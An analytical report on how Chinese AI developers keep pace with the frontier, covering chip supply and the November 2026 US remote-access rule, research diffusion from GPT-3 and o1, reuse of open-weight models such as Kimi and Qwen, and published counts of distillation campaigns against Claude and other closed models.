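Some of followers' computing power comes from Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 percent of its rated speed, the data centre could in theory perform 9.7 × 10^24 operations in less than four days. In practice, software is a serious obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

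Chinese factories also cannot produce enough chips. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, as Huawei does. Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, but it also expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from almost 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing power output in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

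Legal imports could therefore make a large difference. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States allowed the export of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries, which US export controls long allowed. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) summarises reporting by The Information that chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

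Smuggled chips are the hardest to count because buyers and sellers have good reason to hide them. Both smuggling and undisclosed rentals can distort the growth accounting. Outsiders who know only about a follower's domestic chips will underestimate its compute and overestimate how much its methods contributed. They may then look for distillation or theft to explain a gain that came from additional chips.

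### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts overseas rentals of computing power. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), said the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing export restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centres already above that limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the department fears that buyers there will pass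 them on.

The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, or 330 of the newer B200s. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 750 H100s would need about a year to perform 9.7 × 10^24 operations. A Chinese developer could still run small experiments abroad without anyone needing a licence, but it could not train another Kimi K3 at a single site in a reasonable time.

If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, according to people familiar with the company cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Few such estimates come from inside a follower. A six-month delay would be comparable to the entire lag between Chinese and American models. But the sources are anonymous, and they describe a complete loss of access, while the rule allows for licences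 and smaller amounts of compute.

Followers may also find ways to need less compute. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. Its larger GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, is late. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' improved defences against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Because the chip rule and the distillation defences tightened at nearly the same time, a slowdown among Chinese developers in 2027 would not be enough to tell how much they had depended on rented chips and how much on rivals' outputs.

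## How much has spread through published research?

Growth accounting credits a follower with all its gains from better methods, including methods it read about in other people's papers. Published research is the easiest of the five channels to observe, because papers have dates and cite the earlier work they use. This channel has narrowed since 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3 in enough detail for others to try to copy it.

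### The spread of GPT-3

Ben Cottier's 2022 study of GPT-3 for Rethink Priorities is the fullest early attempt to compare the ways a language model's capability reached other developers. It took about 500 hours and drew on public sources and contact with about 30 experts. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022) defines a mechanism of diffusion as the final means by which a developer acquires something another developer already had.

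The study covered four possibilities. In open publication, the original developer makes a model, dataset or method available. In replication, another developer trains a model of the same design from scratch and gets within 2 percent of the original's benchmark scores. In incremental research, a developer makes a fairly small change to an existing method and produces something at least as good. In multiple discovery, two developers arrive at the same result independently.

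Cottier studied nine models in detail. Seven counted as "GPT-3-like", which meant mainly that they had a similar design and used at least 10^23 operations in training.

| Model | Developer | Relation to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | The original, with 175 billion parameters |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Incremental research: a larger model with better results |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Incremental research: a different way of dividing text into tokens |
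| Chinchilla | DeepMind | Incremental research: a more efficient balance of model size and data |
| PaLM | Google | Incremental research: 540 billion parameters and much better results |
| OPT-175B | Meta | Replication, with weights available to researchers on request |
| BLOOM | BigScience, a collaboration started by Hugging Face | Similar but not a replica, with weights open to anyone |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and Chinese research institutions | Unsuccessful attempt, with about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute |
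| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | Unsuccessful replication, with 20 billion parameters |

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, after seven months, while Meta took 23 months to replicate GPT-3 with OPT-175B. In a wider survey, Rethink Priorities found nine GPT-3-like models that developers had built through incremental research before OPT-175B. Cottier suggests they did this because a larger or different model is more useful than a copy and attracts more attention. None of those developers made their weights widely available. Once Meta released OPT-175B, more people could obtain the weights of such a model than had ever built one, so open publication became the main way these models spread.

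The figure of 23 months is probably too low. OPT-175B scored about 2 percent below GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, which was right at the threshold for a replication. People who used both models often found OPT-175B much worse, and Cottier later said he would probably no longer call it a successful replication. In November 2022, almost 30 months after GPT-3's publication, he was 90 percent confident that nobody could simply download a model clearly better than GPT-3.

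### Compute, talent and publicity

Compute was the main obstacle for most developers. Rethink Priorities estimated that an average project of this kind spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries (range 3 to 81 times). EleutherAI could not get enough chips to train a full-sized model. A shortage of skilled engineers was the next biggest constraint, but money could partly make up for inexperience. With about $10 million for compute, a team could afford failed runs and might need only about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience in training large models. With $2 million, only the top three to seven labs had the skill and hardware to succeed.

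DeepMind and Google had enough of both. According to Cottier, they had not fully appreciated how useful a model like GPT-3 would be or how predictably language models improve with scale. His best guess was that GPT-3 brought forward their work on larger models by six months, with a 90 percent range of one to 18 months. He based this partly on the trend in training compute, which suggested that GPT-3 had arrived about 11 months early, and partly on comments from researchers. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told him that DeepMind had already begun to scale up its models but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

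The study ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the most important accelerating factor, ahead of donated compute and open-source training software. Most of that publicity came from sources other than the GPT-3 paper, which OpenAI deliberately made dull and released without its usual blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2 percent of their eventual peak for about six weeks, then rose sharply in July 2020, when people with access to OpenAI's API began showing on Twitter that the model could write working code.

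The technical details in the paper were worth less to a well-funded rival. Rethink Priorities estimated that publishing all the settings of a training run saves 8 percent of the compute needed to replicate the model (range 1 to 20 percent). If the frontier's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in one of the scenarios above, an 8 percent saving is worth

log(1 ÷ 0.92) ÷ log(12) = 0.034 years, or about 12 days.

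Even a 20 percent saving would be worth only about a month. The conversion is crude because it applies a later growth rate to a 2022 estimate. A small team that could not afford to search for good settings would also gain more. But one month is far enough below six to suggest that, for the strongest followers, the news that GPT-3 worked mattered more than the instructions for building it.

### What the study could not see

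The study classifies each case by the final means of acquisition, so it gives little idea of how much each earlier contribution mattered. It counts OPT-175B as a replication, but Meta also used the description in OpenAI's paper, Nvidia's open-source training software Megatron-LM, and part of a dataset that EleutherAI had published. Cottier was aware of this and called such accumulated contributions a "diffusion cascade".

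Any effect of people moving between labs is also counted under other categories. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, before either GPT-3 or Gopher, and the label "incremental research" does not show whether his experience made a difference. Rethink Priorities excluded leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have played a part. Cottier had found no known thefts of such models, but a successful theft might never have come to light.

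The estimates in months are judgements about what companies would otherwise have done, and Cottier had almost no information about Google's and DeepMind's internal plans. He also warns that many of his figures could be several times too high or too low, and that his few cases all concern one kind of model. The cases come from a period when training on a rival's outputs was not yet a serious way to catch up, so the study can't be used to rank today's five channels.

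### Leading labs publish less

The developers published details of all nine models' design, training process and settings. Cottier was 70 percent confident that OpenAI, Google and DeepMind would become less open, mainly because models were becoming more valuable.

OpenAI left the model size, training compute, hardware, dataset and training method out of its March 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. Luong explains that a company has good reason to treat its training know-how, infrastructure and mix of data as trade secrets when its advantage depends on them.

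Labs had held back papers before. Rethink Priorities estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both companies seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to powerful models. If a method gives its inventor an advantage for only a few months, a six-month embargo may protect most of the method's value.

However, companies cannot sell a capability while hiding that it exists. Once a model is on sale, rivals can find out what it does well, how long it takes to answer and how much it costs to use. From the price and speed, they can also estimate rough limits on how much computation each answer requires, although a company may sell below cost. Above all, rivals learn from a successful launch which of many possible research directions paid off. They learned this from GPT-3's API in 2020, and probably again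 from OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2024.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, and that test scores rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the way it scored the model's attempts. It also hid the full reasoning traces, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Rivals therefore learned that the result was possible and roughly which approach to try, but not the details of how OpenAI had achieved it.

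DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November and released R1 two months later. It already had a suitable algorithm, GRPO, which its researchers had published in February 2024, seven months before o1, in a paper about a model for mathematics.

GRPO has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the scores. If r is the score of one attempt, then the amount by which training encourages or discourages that attempt depends on

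A = (r − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If one of four attempts is correct and scores 1, and the other three score 0, the correct attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the correct one and less likely to produce answers like the others. An older method, PPO, normally needs a second model to predict how well an attempt will score, which takes more memory and computation.

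So DeepSeek did not need o1 to find the algorithm, but o1 may have led it to apply that algorithm on a much larger scale. DeepSeek also reported failed experiments with more complicated approaches, which suggests it had no complete recipe to copy. It may still have had help from o1's answers or from people who knew about OpenAI's work.

It is hard to say how many months o1 saved DeepSeek. Alibaba previewed a reasoning model in November 2024, and Moonshot published a detailed report on its own model, Kimi k1.5, the same day DeepSeek released R1. Three Chinese developers produced similar models within about four months of o1's preview, which suggests that o1 prompted all three. But they may already have been moving toward reasoning models, and their pretrained models may only just have become good enough for this kind of training. In that case, o1 saved them much less time.

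DeepSeek gave other developers far more to work with than OpenAI had with o1, because it published both R1's method and its weights. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley used reinforcement learning to produce similar reasoning behaviour in a small model that played an arithmetic game, for about $30 of compute. This was much easier than matching o1, so the two delays are not directly comparable. Still, the result shows that other researchers could start testing the idea almost immediately once they had a description of how it worked.

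### What others learned from Chinese developers

Chinese developers still publish technical details that leading American companies now withhold. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model described the network design, how the company used low-precision numbers to save computation, and how it divided work across chips. The report also said that the full training run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, but DeepSeek did not release the training data. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 explained how the company prevented instabilities that can ruin a large training run.

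Other developers, both Chinese and American, have benefited from these reports. Moonshot built K2 with multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving technique that DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model. Nvidia used GRPO to train a reasoning model based on Meta's Llama.

Luong goes further and argues that Chinese labs have developed architectural and training advances that are now industry standards. Two of her main examples, mixture-of-experts models and chain-of-thought reasoning, are weak support. Google researchers had published large mixture-of-experts language models by 2021 and work on chain-of-thought reasoning in 2022. In February 2024, almost a year before R1, Google said that Gemini 1.5 was a mixture-of-experts model. Luong writes that R1 popularised the mixture-of-experts design for large open models but did not introduce it. GRPO and multi-head latent attention are better evidence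 of Chinese invention.

It is much harder to establish how much the closed frontier models draw on Chinese research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can read every published Chinese report without disclosing which methods they adopt. The public record will therefore make Chinese developers look more dependent on American work than American developers are on Chinese work, even if the leading American companies borrow a great deal.

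### Tracing an idea from one lab to another

Researchers can trace a published method by finding the first paper that describes it and the earliest documented use by each other developer. The time between the two is the adoption lag. A citation strengthens the case that the later developer learned from the first. So does a match in details that could easily have been different, such as unusual settings, because two labs may arrive at the same general approach independently.

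The examples in the table show how much the intervals can vary. Muon, one of the methods listed, is an optimiser, a rule for changing the weights after each batch of training data.

| Method and first publication | Later documented use | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, DeepSeek, February 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, September 2024 | 7 months |
| GRPO, DeepSeek, February 2024 | Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra report, May 2025 | 15 months |
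| Multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek, May 2024 | Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 months |
| Muon, Keller Jordan and colleagues, December 2024 | Moonshot's Moonlight, February 2025 | 2 to 3 months |

These intervals do not measure how long it takes to understand or implement a method. Nvidia's report appeared 15 months after DeepSeek first described GRPO but four months after R1 showed what the algorithm could do in a leading model. Counting from the first paper would miss the effect of that demonstration. Muon's inventors announced it in a blog post, so a search limited to formal papers could give Moonshot too much credit for the idea.

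Publication dates can put models in the wrong order. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020 but published its paper a year later. In the meantime, companies in South Korea, Israel, China and the United States announced GPT-3-like models. Someone who had only the announcement dates might conclude that DeepMind had followed these companies.

Simultaneous discovery is a more basic problem. DeepSeek and Moonshot published similar accounts of training reasoning models on the same day, so neither could have learned the approach from the other's finished report. Both had seen o1 and could read the same earlier research. If Moonshot had published three months later, someone tracing the method's spread might well have counted Moonshot as adopting it from DeepSeek.

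Cottier faced the same difficulty with GPT-3. OpenAI had published its scaling laws, which predict how a language model improves with more compute and data, four months before the GPT-3 paper. An experienced developer could just about have prepared, trained and evaluated a similar model in those four months, and DeepMind was already working on larger models. But no other developer announced a GPT-3-like model until a year after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier concluded that independent discovery had probably played little part and that, without OpenAI's papers, the next developer would have needed about six more months. This is essentially the same judgement as the estimate for DeepMind and Google, so it does not independently confirm that estimate.

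Uncited borrowing leads to the opposite error, an undercount. A company that publishes no account of its training will appear to have adopted nothing. Even an open report may leave out a failed method that showed researchers what to avoid, or a conversation that convinced them to try an approach. Citations are also a poor measure of how much each paper contributed, because a paper cited out of courtesy counts the same as one that was essential to building the model.

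Adoption records are therefore most useful for showing that a specific method was available and that somebody used it. To estimate the months gained, an analyst would also need to know when the second lab began its own work and what alternatives it had. Internal experiment logs could provide some of that information, but they are among the records companies are least willing to share.

### How much companies value secrecy

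Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the grounds that it could accelerate other AI developers. Some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to conceal.

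When a British parliamentary committee asked about the basis for the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

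Anthropic evidently believes that competitors could gain from information alone, without its weights or chips. This fits what happened with GPT-3 and o1, when knowing what worked may have saved rivals months. It also suggests that much of the most useful knowledge no longer reaches competitors through papers. They may still gain a little from the published conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI's contribution to research likely explains most of the acceleration.

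The redactions do not show how much time the missing evidence would have saved a rival. Anthropic considers the information highly commercially sensitive and cannot take it back after publishing, so it has reason to withhold material that might be useful, even if most of it would make little difference.

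## What have released model weights contributed?

While the leading American companies were publishing less about their methods, other developers gave away finished models, which anyone with suitable hardware could use immediately.

### What the weights allow

A developer who holds a model's weights can run it privately, while a company that runs an API can read its customers' requests. The developer can also change the model more freely. Some companies let API customers fine-tune a closed model on the company's servers, but those customers never receive the new weights and can use only the training methods the company offers.

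Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, went much further with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company continued K2.5's pretraining on a large body of text, most of it code. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning on simulated sessions of its own tool, adjusting all of the model's roughly one trillion parameters. Cursor launched the result, Composer 2, in March 2026.

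The weights also reveal the model's architecture, because the files give the size and arrangement of every layer. Most developers of large open-weight models publish a technical report as well, so it is often impossible to tell whether a rival learned the design from the report or from the files.

Finally, the holder can use the model as a teacher and see more than its finished answers. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. An API usually returns only the chosen token, sometimes with the probabilities of a few alternatives. Let p(x) be the teacher's probability for token x, and q(x) the student's. Training on text alone minimises

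−log q(chosen token)

while training on the full probabilities minimises

−Σ p(x) log q(x), summed over all tokens.

If the teacher gives "car" 60 percent, "vehicle" 30 percent and "truck" 10 percent, a written answer contains only one of the three words, but the student can learn from the probabilities how well each one fits. Cursor used this method within Composer 2. To make the model faster, it added layers that predict several tokens ahead and trained them to match the exact probabilities of the model's main output. The method is harder to use between unrelated models because they often divide text into different tokens.

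### From LLaMA to Qwen

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights only to approved researchers, under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the internet forum 4chan, and anyone could then get the weights. Meta had found that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of the size. Four months earlier, Cottier had doubted that anyone could download such a model.

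People built on LLaMA almost immediately. By mid-March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford had also fine-tuned the smallest version on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. Their model, Alpaca, followed instructions much better than LLaMA did.

The leak of Meta's first Llama model probably had a modest effect. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use, so the leak gave the public a model of this class about four and a half months early. The effect would be larger if the leak helped persuade Meta to release Llama 2 so freely.

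None of this put Llama's users at the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two weeks after the leak. The research firm SemiAnalysis later combined four benchmarks into a single score. The largest Llama 2 model scored 39.9, while OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. No open model matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, until DeepSeek V3 did in December.

DeepSeek released R1 a month later under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, credits this decision with inspiring many other labs, mostly Chinese, to release their models on similar terms. Baidu and Moonshot, which had kept most of their models closed, moved toward open releases in 2025, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*. DeepSeek also expressly allowed other developers to distil R1, whereas the Llama 2 licence had banned using that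 model's outputs to improve other language models.

### What the adoption figures measure

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. They found that Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 1 percent of new fine-tunes and other adaptations in January 2024 and 69 percent in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 percent. By March 2026, people had downloaded the tracked Chinese models 1.15 billion times and the American ones 723 million times.

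Lambert and Brand count a model as a derivative if it has more than five downloads and its uploader names one of the tracked models as its parent. They exclude copies that were only converted to run on home computers. Their figures are a good guide to which models people choose for published adaptations, but they omit private adaptations and those whose makers do not name the parent.

Composer 2 is one of the adaptations they miss, because Cursor sells access to the model without releasing its weights. Cursor's launch announcement did not mention Kimi either. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that the connection became public when an outside developer found a reference to K2.5 in the responses from Cursor's API. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor and said the use was part of an authorised commercial partnership, in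 a message reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026). Technical tests can sometimes detect that one model was built from another, but nobody knows how many similar cases remain hidden.

Estimates of the number of Qwen derivatives also vary widely. Luong put it at more than 100,000 at the end of 2025. Hugging Face counted 151,448 in August 2026, with 180 to 210 new ones a day since January, according to a passage quoted by Constellation Research. That rate adds about 40,000 in seven months, so the count is consistent with Luong's figure. Alibaba's own figure that August was more than 300,000 (Fortune, 2026), which may include derivatives on other websites or use a looser definition.

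Alibaba also reported more than 3 billion downloads in six months, or about 500 million a month, but Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million for Qwen in February. Fortune compared Alibaba's total with 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. The Google and Meta figures came from Hugging Face, so the comparison may greatly exaggerate Qwen's lead.

A download is any request for a model's files, so automated software tests may add thousands to a small model's count, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers adds one. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the tracked models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax together. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August report, says models with more than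 100 billion parameters account for 1 percent of all-time downloads. A rival trying to reach the frontier would mostly want models of that size, so download totals reveal very little about how much rivals use released weights to catch up.

The size of China's lead also depends on which models are counted. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 851,000 models, hundreds of times as many as *The ATOM Report*. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of all Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8 percent.

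Actual use can differ from download and derivative counts. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, gave Lambert and Brand monthly figures for its ten most-used open models. Meta's share of those models' tokens fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero that August, while Llama was still one of the most downloaded families and the parent of about a tenth of new derivatives. Xiaomi went from zero to 27.2 percent within about a month of releasing one model, though that model barely registered in the download figures.

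### Reuse in both directions

Chinese developers learned a great deal from Llama. Meinhardt and colleagues write that many at first built on Meta's model and its architecture. One early project added 20,000 Chinese tokens to Llama's vocabulary and continued pretraining the model on Chinese text. In November 2023 the start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B, which used Llama's architecture with a few parts renamed, although 01.AI had trained the weights from scratch. DeepSeek wrote in its January 2024 report on its first general language model that the detailed design largely followed Llama's.

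A year later DeepSeek made six smaller models by fine-tuning versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on answers from R1. DeepSeek says that one of them, with 32 billion parameters, outperforms OpenAI's o1-mini. DeepSeek trained R1 itself from its own V3 model. Luong lists R1 as built on Qwen and Llama, which is true only of the smaller models. That error would make DeepSeek's most important model look like an adaptation of an American one.

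Developers outside China now often build on Chinese models. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model. The AI Wire reports that most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters build on Chinese ones. Nvidia was one of the few companies still using Llama as a base in mid-2025, according to Interconnects.

The American start-up Thinking Machines borrowed more selectively for Inkling, an open-weight model it released in July 2026. The company pretrained the model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters, so the formula used above for Kimi K3 gives about 1.1 × 10^25 pretraining operations. Its expert layers largely follow the design of DeepSeek V3, including the method for spreading work evenly among the experts. Inkling's method for tracking the order of tokens differs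 from the one most developers use.

Thinking Machines also used example answers from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, in the first training step after pretraining, before large-scale reinforcement learning. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) placed this step less precisely, in the final phase of training. Thinking Machines says the step took a small fraction of the compute, and that reasoning scores kept rising throughout more than 30 million attempts at reinforcement learning tasks.

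Inkling scored close to Kimi K2.5 on several tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, it scored 77.6 percent, against 76.8 percent for K2.5 and 95.0 percent for Claude Fable 5. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 63.8 percent against K2.5's 51.3 percent. These results do not show how much the borrowed answers helped. They may have taught Inkling little more than the form of a good answer, or saved the company months of paying people to write examples. To find out, Thinking Machines would have to repeat the later training without those answers. Even then, the result would measure the value of all the open-weight teachers together, since the company could probably have replaced K2.5 with another one.

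### Can a released model take another developer to the frontier?

Downloading a released model gives a developer that model's level of ability and no more. Suppose the frontier stands at 174 on the ECI, the best open-weight model at 166 and a developer's own model at 150. The developer can use the 166-point model immediately, but needs another source for the remaining eight points to reach the frontier. A developer whose own model scores 168 would gain nothing by switching to the open-weight model.

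Developers can improve a released model with further training, but the frontier advances in the meantime. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out. A developer who then spent three months improving it would need gains equal to about five months of frontier progress to catch up. That is six to eight points on the ECI, depending on whether the frontier rises at its average pace since 2024 or its faster recent pace.

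Cursor came close to doing this in one field, less than two months after Moonshot released K2.5. The table gives scores from Cursor's own tests, with the original developers' figures in brackets where Cursor lists them.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 (73.0) | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 (50.8) | 61.7 | 66.5 (75.1) |

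The gain is largest on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work and ran in the same tool it had used for training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 is less than one point above the score Moonshot reported for K2.5. The gain on Terminal-Bench falls between the two and is probably the best sign of a real but narrower improvement. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a successor, Composer 2.5, came third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, so the approach also worked on an outside test. But these are all coding tests, and Cursor did not try to match the frontier in other fields.

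Cursor supplied most of the compute for Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. The company said that about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2 came from the Kimi base. Cursor's share rose to 85 percent for Composer 2.5, which started from the same weights, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). Cursor therefore used about three times the base's compute on Composer 2 and almost six times on Composer 2.5.

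Those shares understate how much the weights helped Cursor. Cursor also avoided collecting trillions of tokens of general training data and running the experiments needed before a large pretraining run. For GPT-3, those experiments used about three times as much compute as the final run. But Cursor did not need K2.5 in particular, since Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5 scored 42.7 on CursorBench, higher than K2.5 did before Cursor's training. Cursor might have lost only a few weeks without Moonshot's release, but it might have had no comparable model of its own if there had been no large open-weight models at all.

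Released models can also speed up developers who train from scratch. Developers can use them to generate training data, as was done for Inkling and the K2 Team's models, or to test training methods at low cost. Before committing to its large run, Cursor tried its pretraining recipe on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, using three amounts of compute. Versions that predicted code better after pretraining also did better after reinforcement learning, which suggested that the extra pretraining was worth paying for. Frontier developers can run such experiments too, so the experiments don't necessarily narrow the gap.

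Released weights probably have little effect on China's lag today. Chinese developers took the lead in open-weight models in December 2024, according to Lambert and Brand, and still held it in Raschka's comparison two years later. The leading Chinese developer would therefore end up with a weaker model if it replaced its own with an American release. Llama's designs and weights probably helped Chinese developers more in 2023 and 2024, when many of them were training their first large models. Chinese firms also still learn from one another's releases. But the strongest American models are closed, so if American models are helping the leading Chinese developer keep up now, the help is more likely to come from those models' outputs than from released weights.

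## What is known about the scale of distillation from rivals' models?

A company that sells access to a closed model can log every request but cannot see what customers later do with the replies, and outsiders cannot see the logs. Nearly all the public figures on distillation come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and does not offer its Claude models commercially in China.

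### Anthropic's counts

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, described in a news report carried by Euronext, the company said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million through almost 25,000 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives counts for five companies. All the figures are minimums. The last column divides each count by the number of days it covers.

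| Published | Company | Period covered | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Not stated | 13 million | Unknown |
| February | Moonshot | Not stated | 3.4 million | Unknown |
| February | DeepSeek | Not stated | 150,000 | Unknown |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
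| September | Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| September | Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals cover periods of very different lengths, so they are a poor guide to who distilled most intensively. Moonshot's September total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's covers only two weeks, and DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's.

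The two counts for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count many exchanges from May and early June twice. Together they imply between 151 million and 180 million exchanges from 22 April to the end of July. At least 122 million of these appear to have come after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Alibaba may have increased its requests, or Anthropic may since have linked more of the earlier traffic to the company.

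DeepSeek's count changed even more. In February it was so low that the newsletter Latent Space guessed DeepSeek had done most of its distilling earlier, for V3 and R1, or was better at hiding it. The newsletter also noted that Anthropic had not accused Alibaba's Qwen team or Z.ai. By September Anthropic had accused both, and it attributed about 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek over two weeks as it had in its entire February count. A company's absence from one of these lists is therefore weak evidence that it was not distilling.

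### What OpenAI, Google and the US government reported

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the capabilities of American laboratories. OpenAI also said it had detected new, disguised ways of collecting its models' outputs (Bloomberg, carried in the Taipei Times, 2026). The company had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek's R1 came out.

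The same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy the reasoning of Google's Gemini models in languages other than English. Google said it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the models' hidden reasoning. It blamed researchers and private companies around the world for such attempts, without naming any. Yusuf Mahmood went further than the report when he cited it in written testimony to the House committee, stating that all major American AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese ones.

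In April the White House said in a memo quoted by Lawfare that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running industrial-scale campaigns through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In a joint advisory published on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

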